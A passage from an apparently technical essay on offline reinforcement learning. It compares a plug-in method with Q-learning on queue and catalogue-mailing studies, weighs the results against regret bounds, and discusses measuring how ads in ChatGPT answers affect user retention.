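The plug-in method has an advantage in this problem because it needs future values for only 21 queue lengths. The details of today's request affect tomorrow's queue only through the decision. The Q-learning methods treat the ten numbers and the queue length as a single state, so they have to learn how value varies with all of them. The plug-in method would not have this advantage at a firm whose users' traits affect later states.

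The logs also covered the new policy well. A good policy keeps the queue short, whereas the simulation's arrival and service rates imply that under the old policy it was most often around 13 people long. But the queue was empty about 1.8% of the time. The longest logs therefore contain around 370 requests that arrived at an empty queue, out of about 15,000, and both actions were common among them. The old policy performed poorly because it ignored the queue, but this also made its logs useful. Ignoring the queue probably also explains the weak result for conservative Q-learning, which stays closer to the logged behavior.

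### Comparing the tests with the bounds

The error bounds concern regret, but the studies measured different things.

| Study | Policy estimated from a log? | Real customers? | Result measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simester and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Gain over the old policy: six months of profit plus estimated later value |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | No | Payoff compared with simpler policies |
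| Hu and colleagues | Yes | No | Reward compared with the best possible policy |

Only Hu and colleagues measured the regret of an estimated policy, which they could do because they had written the simulator. With real customers, nobody knows the optimal policy or the true transition probabilities, so a field test can show an improvement over the old policy but not how far the new policy falls short of the optimal one.

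The worst-case bounds would have been too loose to serve as useful forecasts for the catalogue test. An interest rate of 3% a month corresponds to β = 0.984 per mailing period. With 4,703 observations, Hoeffding's inequality puts a single transition probability within 0.02 of the truth at 95% confidence. If every state had an error of that size, the simulation lemma would bound the value error at 1.2 · V_max, which is more than the highest value any customer could have. With the 71 observations in the smallest cell, the bound would be 9.7 · V_max. The forecasts for two of the three groups were still close.

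The theory is better at predicting where a policy will fail. In the state where only 7% of observations were unmailed, pessimistic value iteration would make the allowance for error 3.6 times as large for not mailing as for mailing. Counting dates instead of customers would widen the difference. The method would therefore have tended to keep mailing the best customers, as the company decided to do after paying for the test.

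### Ads in AI answers and continued use

To apply the plug-in method, the operator of a generative engine would need to know how ads affect retention. The figures published in late 2026 mostly concern advertisers. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced tools that help businesses measure the effect of their ads in ChatGPT. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) adds that OpenAI is exploring experiments that compare geographic regions, and that one measurement firm found a statistically significant increase in sales for a wellness brand. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examined who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. Data on sales and exposure help to estimate what an ad earns, but they don't measure whether the people who see it come back.

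The ad earnings recorded in early logs may not last. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, calculates that a click on a ChatGPT ad is worth about $0.26 to advertisers at Google's rate of return, while one known account paid $1.72. If prices fall towards $0.26, payoffs estimated from those logs will be far too high. In the small example, an ad payoff only 16% higher is enough to make ads look like the better choice.

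ChatGPT's ad rules also create gaps in the data. OpenAI assesses whether a conversation is suitable for advertising and keeps ads out of sensitive ones, so the logs have no overlap for those conversations. The assessment can also confound the data from the other conversations.

The design of the regional experiments could also measure retention, with return visits as the outcome instead of sales. Randomizing individual users would take fewer people than randomizing regions. A firm would need about 15,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the return rate from 90% to 89%. In the small example, a fall of that size would lower the value of showing an ad by 0.023, about half of the gap between the two formats.
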